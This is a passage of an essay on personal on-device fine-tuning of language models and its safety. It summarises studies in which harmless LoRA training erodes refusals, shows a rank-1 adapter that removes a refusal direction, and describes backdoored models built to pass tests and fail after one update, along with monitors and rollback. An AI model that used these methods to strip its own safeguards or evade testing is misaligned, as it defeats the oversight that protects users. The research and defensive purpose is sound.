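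Batching is therefore a weak argument against personalization, but it is still a reason to personalize models on a server. Gwern suggests that a host such as Thinking Machines could run many users' adapters together. He expects small adapters to run out of capacity eventually, because his ideal user would generate billions of tokens of training data, partly by having the model rewrite and expand the records. At 2,700 tokens a day, a phone user would need about a thousand years to reach one billion.

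A phone can't batch requests from different people, but its owner has already paid for it and its processor is idle for most of the day. Using that spare capacity requires little beyond electricity and battery life. Raffel calls it a "happy accident" that consumer machines can run a model for one user at a useful speed. Reading the weights is the slow part, so the machine needs fast memory more than it needs the arithmetic power of a data centre. Sparse models help by using only some of their weights for each token. Raffel's example, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. It needs a laptop's memory but reads about as many weights per token as a 3-billion-weight phone model.

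Raffel also hopes that local models would spread out electricity demand, which large data centres now concentrate in a few places. They probably would, but total demand could rise. A data centre processing a full batch shares the energy needed to read the model's weights among many users, while a laptop running the same model uses all of that energy for one user.

Gwern considers local models a dangerous temptation. He quotes the software developer Moxie Marlinspike, who wrote that people don't want to run their own servers "and never will". Homes have limited power and unreliable internet connections, and a relative or a thief can get at the machine. But the system Gwern has in mind would cost over $1,000 a month and direct other AI agents around the clock, leaving no idle time to use. An assistant that drafts emails on a phone doesn't need a server or an administrator. Raffel's version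 is closer to what Gwern criticizes, and Raffel admits that choosing and setting up a local model is still confusing, even with user-friendly software.

Gwern would rather use sealed cloud servers. Special hardware would let the user verify which software is running and would prevent the operator from reading the data. If such servers work as he describes, they would offer much of the privacy of local training with better hardware. The user would still depend on a company to keep them running.

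### How good a base model one person can run

All personal training starts from a base model that somebody else made. If the best base models are closed, users have to choose between a stronger model that a company controls and a weaker one that they control.

In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar gap, with the open model GLM-5.2 matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

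The real lag may be longer than Epoch AI's four-month average. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's average has the same bias, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

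These figures also describe models that hardly anyone can run at home. Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion weights, and its smaller version has 276 billion (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) confirms that the smaller version is now out. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. The table gives the memory each model's weights would take up at an average of 4.5 bits per weight, and training would need more.

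| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory (GB) | Where the weights would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 | 1.7 | Phone |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 | 20 | Laptop with 48 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 276 | 155 | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| Inkling | 975 | 548 | Server |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 1,575 | Several servers |

The lag appears longer for a model that fits on a laptop, based on Epoch's data. The hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an earlier model of the same size as Raffel's example, scored 144.9 after its release in February 2026. OpenAI's closed model o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so ten months is only a rough estimate of the lag. Phone models have about a tenth as many weights and are presumably further behind.

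Raffel thinks the gap between local models and the best ones won't matter for long, because local models will soon be good enough for most tasks. On another index, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which many people found very capable. Sorting messages or drafting a reply doesn't require the best model. But however good local models get, the gap may still matter to someone competing for work against people with better models.

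Pooled learning could also change the lag. Open-weight developers have kept up partly because much of the useful training data is public. If the best data came from millions of private sessions with a closed model, they would have no direct access to it. They could still get some of the knowledge by training their models on text the closed model had written. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports a similar use of other models' data in Thinking Machines' Inkling, whose final training stage used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. A user who picks an American open model to avoid relying on a Chinese one may therefore still get some of the Chinese model's behavior.

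Open models cost a lot to develop, and their users pay little or nothing for them. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that Thinking Machines doesn't plan to make money from Inkling and earns its revenue from Tinker. Customers can download what they train on Tinker, but few could run a model of Inkling's size without renting servers. Raffel worries that companies will stop giving models away as costs rise, and he wants governments to pay for open ones. If companies did stop, the models people had already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer ones each year.

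### Whether local updates could end up in a pool after all

Patel thinks merging many users' updates into the main model is technically harder than updating one user's weights, but he expects researchers to solve the problem. If they do, a company could let people train adapters on their own devices for years and then ask for them.

Merging adapters takes some care. Averaging the thin matrices separately can destroy what they learned. In the smallest possible case, one user's adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, and another's has B = −1 and A = −1. Both make the same change to the base model, because both products are 1. But the average of the two Bs is 0, and so is the average of the two As, so the merged adapter does nothing. Averaging the products keeps the change:

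(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) / 2 = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

Averaging the products across N users keeps what all the adapters share and shrinks anything found in only one to 1/N of its strength. A company would usually want this, because it would get the skills that many people taught their models and lose most of each person's quirks. Samsung's experiments with task adapters suggest that merging would still lower quality somewhat, and nobody has tried it with thousands of personal adapters.

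The company could also pay for the personal models' answers to a set of questions and train its own model on those answers, without collecting the adapters. This would work even if people used different base models. Gwern imagines a voluntary version in which personal models answer surveys for public research and select what is safe to reveal.

Users could also pool their adapters for their own benefit. A group of nurses or translators might merge theirs into a shared open model, which would give them some of the experience that a leading company collects from its customers. They would then have to find and deal with planted content and spreading errors themselves, probably with fewer people than a company would have.

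Local training therefore prevents pooling only while people choose not to share, and the subsidies Patel predicts would pressure them to share. Adapters for a phone maker's built-in model would be the easiest to collect, because they would all have the same base model and format, and the company that wanted them would also control the software on the phones.

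## Safety testing when every user's copy changes

The sixth premise of the argument for local learning is that it doesn't create equal risks of its own. The most serious of these risks concerns safety testing. Before a laboratory releases a model, testers ask it for malware or help with a weapon and check that it refuses. Their results describe one set of weights, so if those weights then change on every phone, the results no longer describe the models people use.

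The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users are security researchers, so it learns more about breaking into software than it knew when it was tested. Others, mostly honest developers with work to finish, push back when it refuses a request. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it learns to comply when they push back.

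*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the same problem as the loss of a last-mover advantage. Developers can now do safety training and testing after all other training, and ordinary use can't undo the safety training or invalidate the test results. A model that keeps learning trains on the user's data after the developer has finished, which could do both.

### One shared model or a million different ones

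A provider with one shared model can test each new version, watch how it behaves and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Frequent updates make this harder. Wilf-Townsend (2025) reports in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the coding-assistant company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day. Experts who test whether a model could help someone with biological weapons can't repeat their work that often. The LessWrong post predicts that companies will let a model learn internally and release fixed snapshots as often as they can test them.

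Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that learning makes a model unsafe. If a million people share one model, there is a 1% chance that all of them get an unsafe one. If each person has a separate model and the models fail independently, about 10,000 people will almost certainly get an unsafe one. The expected number of people affected is the same in both cases, but the shared failure is much easier to notice because it produces thousands of similar complaints. A failure on one phone produces one complaint at most, and the owner may never notice that the assistant now answers requests it used to refuse.

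Separate models might not fail independently, though. If the training method itself wears away safety behaviour, it will do so on every phone. That would make local learning more dangerous but also easier to test in advance. The developer could train adapters on several hundred realistic histories before release and test those. If 1% of adapters turn out unsafe, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

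1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Research on fine-tuning suggests that such a common cause exists. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that training a model on harmless data can make it less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss of safety as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then sent them harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, came closer to continual learning by training rank-16 adapters on three tasks in turn (completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.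 The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The two studies used different requests, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model | Harmless training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All weights, 100 examples | 6.2 | 75.4 |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, 100 examples | 6.2 | 2.4 |
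| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 6.2 | 44.8 |
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Llama 3 8B | LoRA, three tasks | 5.8 | 33.5 |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral 7B | LoRA, three tasks | 52.1 | 68.7 |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Gemma 2 9B | LoRA, three tasks | 2.1 | 8.5 |

Training only an adapter is much safer than training all the weights, but the protection fades as the amount of data grows. It also varies between models, and Qwen barely changed. Depending on the task order, Llama 3 answered between 20% and 52% of the harmful requests at the end, and it did worst when the science questions came last.

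Other studies mostly found that harmless training weakens safety too. In *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), training adapters on medicine, then law, then code lowered Llama 2's safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. The score combines refusals with truthfulness and lack of bias. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker safety after LoRA training on school maths, including in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, which is small enough for a phone. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, where harmless LoRA training raised the refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

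Fewer refusals can also be an improvement. Before training on the three tasks, Llama 3 refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Afterward, it refused 12%.

None of these studies used personal records or a phone's training settings, but a rough comparison is possible because the AdamW optimizer moves each weight by at most about the learning rate at each step. In the run with 5,000 examples, Guo, Chen and colleagues took about 780 steps with a learning rate of 0.0002, so a weight could move by up to about 0.16. A phone that trained on five records a day, with the iPhone study's three passes and learning rate of 0.00001, would take about 5,500 steps in a year. Its weights could move by up to 0.055, which is about a third as far, but more than ten times as far as in the run with 100 examples, which did no harm. The adapters differ in rank and placement, so this is not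 a forecast, but it suggests that a test in the first month would be of little use for predicting the model's safety in the second or third year.

### Why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore

Guo, Chen and colleagues studied a model that no longer refused harmful requests after full fine-tuning. At each layer, they measured how strongly the intermediate results favoured opening words that refuse over ones that comply. The signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance now rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the final layer's result with the safe model's restored 97% of the original margin in favour of refusing. The fine-tuned model still contained the information that a request was harmful, but that information mostly no longer affected its response.

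This explains why repair takes little training. Training on ten examples of refusals was enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 refusals were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with an apology also helped a lot, without any training. This cut harmful answers from 60% to 2% in a version of Llama with extra safety training.

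Choosing the training examples carefully is less effective. A model fully fine-tuned on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful ones still answered 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% for random examples. A phone therefore couldn't rely on screening its owner's messages for anything suspicious.

### A model that passes every test and fails after one update

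All these experiments started from ordinary models. Someone could also build a model to go wrong after an update, and no test of its answers before the update would reveal this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* from the fact that different weights can produce identical answers.

Take a model with two weights in a row, so that its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. One copy has the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both multiply every input by 1, so no question can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on the input 1 with the target 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 0.1, and the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight:

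First copy: w₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.99, so the output is 0.98

Second copy: w₁ = 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9.999 and w₂ = 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0, so the output is 0

Training on the same harmless example barely changes one copy and wipes out the other. A large network has an enormous number of such hidden settings. Bakman and colleagues prove that someone can choose them so that one training step on any given data, however harmless, produces a forbidden answer of their choice. A wider network can contain more of these hidden answers.

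They then built working examples by a different route, training Llama 3.2 3B to behave well at first but badly after one further training step on 32 harmless instructions. The model handled 95% of a set of harmful requests safely before the step and 9% afterwards. Another version, trained to lie after the step, answered 55% of trivia questions correctly before it and 6% afterwards. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed after the same step. Training on other everyday instructions also triggered the bad behaviour, but a step on maths problems triggered very little of it. They add in a short summary of the work that the bad behaviour persists over hundreds more steps.

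Bakman and colleagues leave open whether anything like this happens unless someone causes it deliberately. The practical danger is a supplier who designs a base model to fail when it is trained further, since every phone that trains the model could trigger the same failure. Testers can look for it by applying trial updates to the model and retesting it. The trial data would have to resemble real owners' records, because training on maths problems would not have revealed the failure in this case.

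### Do successive updates drift towards misalignment?

A model is misaligned when it has aims or habits that its developers tried to prevent. The LessWrong post suggests two ways in which a long series of harmless-looking updates could make a model misaligned. First, learning on the job amounts to another stage of training whose only objective is to do that job well. Developers can remove examples that teach bad habits before they train a model, but nobody selects the examples that come up in use.

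The second is value systematization, researcher Richard Ngo's term for replacing many values with a simpler one that seems to cover them all. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these values conflict, and might settle them by always ranking one above the others. A model with fixed weights and no memory loses that ranking when the conversation ends, but a model that keeps learning could retain it and build on it.

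Drift adds up faster when updates push a model in the same direction. If each of 365 daily updates moved a model by one unit, it would typically end up about √365, or 19, units from its starting point if the directions were random, and 365 units away if they were all the same. Updates from personal data could consistently push a model away from refusing, because people's ratings, tags and emails almost always show a task being done rather than declined, so most training examples reward giving an answer.

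Even so, safety doesn't erode steadily. In one of the orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested, Mistral's share of harmful answers fell from 73% to 58% in the last stage, though it stayed above its starting level. None of these fine-tuning experiments shows a model acquiring harmful aims from harmless data, which is different from answering more requests. Ten examples quickly restored refusals, which suggests that the damage is shallow.

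Value systematization seems a remote danger for a phone model of 3 billion weights that drafts emails. It is a more serious concern for strong models that work alone for weeks and save their conclusions. The post expresses cautious optimism that better training of a model's character will make it harder to override.

### Whether updates are bounded and legible

According to the LessWrong post, drift is much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are unbounded if they can take the model arbitrarily far from the version testers examined, and opaque if nobody can read what changed, though both properties are matters of degree.

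Saved notes are the easiest kind of learning for people to read, and software can check them too. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) used a text-comparison model to score changes to AI agents' instruction files. For 91% of 68 labelled edits, the method correctly identified whether the edit made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. Nobody can yet run a comparable check on the numbers in an adapter.

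A small adapter looks bounded because it has few weights, but a low rank doesn't limit the size of the change, and a change in one direction can be enough to remove refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite earlier work on 13 open models in which removing a single direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals. If r is that direction, with length 1, removing it from a layer's output Wx gives:

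Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (W − r rᵀW)x

The change to the matrix, −r(rᵀW), is one column times one row, so it is a rank-1 LoRA adapter with B = −r and A = rᵀW. An adapter would need to do this in every matrix that writes to the model's main activations, whereas the iPhone study adapted only two matrices per block. However, the adapters in the three-task experiment weakened refusals even though they were attached only to the attention matrices, so limiting which matrices are adapted doesn't guarantee that refusals will hold either.

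*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that low-rank training (LoRA) can also teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without weakening their reasoning. In the tests by Bakman and colleagues, the amount of hidden behaviour an adapter could hold rose roughly in proportion to its rank. A lower rank therefore reduces how much can go wrong, but it doesn't rule out the most serious failures.

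An actual limit would have to restrict the size of the change or its effect on the model's answers. The phone could multiply the adapter's contribution by a number below 1, or stop training once the model's predictions drift too far from the base model's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule for all learning models, which would require new tests when a model drifts past a limit. The limit is hard to choose because a very small change in some directions could matter more than a large change in others.

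By these measures, a personal adapter is opaque and only loosely bounded. But the phone can switch it off and return to the weights the laboratory tested.

### What local training adds to deliberate misuse

Someone who wants a model without safeguards can get one without on-device learning, either by training an open-weight model on harmful examples or by downloading one that somebody else has already retrained. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, LoRA-trained models complied with 94 to 96% of harmful requests when harmful question-and-answer pairs made up only 5% of their training data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several defences against such training and found that they delay the loss of safety but don't prevent it.

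Routine local training therefore gives little new ability to a determined person with an open model. It matters more for the closed models built into phones, which their owners can't retrain now. If phone makers let owners train adapters on any text, owners could train away the model's refusals. Phone makers could reduce this risk by controlling what the adapter trains on, but this would give users less of the control that local learning is meant to provide.

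A 3-billion-weight phone model without safeguards is less useful to a criminal than a much larger open model on a rented server, because it contains less knowledge. The new problem with local training is that it could accidentally weaken safeguards for owners who never wanted that, including parents whose children use the same phone. Weaker refusals could also make the assistant more likely to follow harmful instructions in a stranger's email.

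Laboratories can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that a model has less harmful knowledge to draw on when its refusals fail. The LessWrong post cites research in which this filtering was the strongest defence against harmful fine-tuning. A model that keeps learning could acquire the missing knowledge later. Filtering should remain mostly effective for ordinary personal adapters, because data such as emails and restaurant reviews rarely contains instructions for making weapons. It offers less protection against someone who deliberately trains the model on technical papers, though that person could also put the papers in the prompt.

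### Checks and repairs on the phone

The least demanding check is to run a fixed set of test prompts. After every stage of training, Guo, Wu and Yiu gave the model 200 harmful requests and had a second model judge the answers. If refusals fell more than 5% below the original rate, they ran 200 steps of corrective training. This happened only three times in 15 stages, because their method also steers ordinary training away from directions that matter for safety. With the full method, Llama 2 ended with a safety score of 85.2 instead of 43.6.

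A phone may not have room for a second model to judge the answers. It could instead compare the probabilities of refusing and complying at the start of each answer. At the iPhone's sustained speed, a forward pass takes about 0.004 seconds per token, so 200 prompts of 50 tokens would take about 40 seconds. Some models may open with a refusal and then help anyway, so this first screen would still need an occasional full test to back it up.

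The phone must keep test prompts out of the training data, or the adapter will learn to pass the test. The prompts should also change over time, since anyone can read them once they are stored on millions of phones. Paula and colleagues' measure of drift, described earlier, could help detect changes that the prompts don't cover.

Automatic rollback only works if the phone compares each updated model with the base model. If refusals fall by 0.1 percentage points a day, every update looks fine next to the previous day's adapter, but after a year the refusal rate has fallen by about 36 points. The LessWrong post suggests holding back updates until a monitor approves them, which suits phones well because an adapter is a separate file. When a test fails, a short corrective training run is better than restoring a month-old adapter because it keeps everything the adapter learned.

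Repeated safety training could prevent many of these failures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task's 5,000. These 500 consisted of 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked suspicious. They compared two ways of using them on Llama 3, over three of the task orders. In the first, the model trained on written refusals and helpful answers. It then answered only 1% of harmful requests, but it refused 25% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 5%. In the second, the model learned to reproduce the base model's scores for every possible next token. It then answered 5% of harmful requests and refused 4.5% of harmless ones, both close to the base model's rates.

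The second method suits adapters because the phone already has the base model and can get its scores by switching the adapter off. One safety example for every ten personal ones would add about 10% to the training time, or nine seconds to a 90-second update. However, the method can't make the model safer than it was before training. Mistral's base model answered 52% of the harmful requests, and the version trained this way still answered 47%.

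In the longer run, researchers might inspect the weights directly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected after its engine has changed. Inspection would be faster than testing thousands of prompts and might catch damage before the model's behaviour changes, but the parts to check are hard to identify. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how closely each trained Mistral model kept the base model's refusal direction, with 1 meaning no change. The model trained with no protection scored 0.74 and answered 70% of harmful requests, while the model trained on written refusals scored 0.72 and answered 1%. Checking that direction alone would not have distinguished one of the least safe models from the safest.

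### Who is responsible for a model its owner has changed

Wilf-Townsend describes an insurance agent who uses a specialized assistant that learns from use. A laboratory made sure its base model didn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapted the model for insurers. Over time, the agent unintentionally teaches the assistant to discriminate against clients. The agent is the least able to notice or prevent this change, and the laboratory, which knows most about such failures, no longer controls the model.

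Responsibility for a phone assistant that trains on its owner's records divides in a similar way. The company that writes the training software seems best placed to prevent harm from ordinary use, since it chooses the learning rate, the checks and the rules for rollback. It can also test its method on sample histories, which no owner could do. The case is different if an owner deliberately trains the model to help with a crime. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding such users responsible, but leaves open how much blame the developer should share for making a tool that people can change this way.

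The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use computation to indicate when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. If that amount is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that EU law classes as a systemic risk.

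The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. It also fits a phone that trains an adapter with gradient checkpointing. A year of daily updates at 2,700 tokens a day, with three passes, comes to about 3 million training tokens. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ operations

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, so the owner would have to keep training for more than 600,000 years to reach it. Under this test, personal training never makes anyone a provider. That is reasonable for people who only want a better assistant, but the threshold measures only computation, and training that makes a model less safe can fall far below it. Training on the 100 short examples that removed most of Llama's refusals took less computation than a year of phone updates.

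Regulators could instead monitor individual copies as they change. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to do so but warns about the effect on privacy. An inspector who examined a personal adapter might learn what was in its owner's messages. A less intrusive rule could require the software to run its safety tests locally and report only whether the model passed. The software could also keep a private log of which records went into each update, so that the owner or a court could trace a failure. An owner with full control of an open-weight model could switch off the tests and the log.
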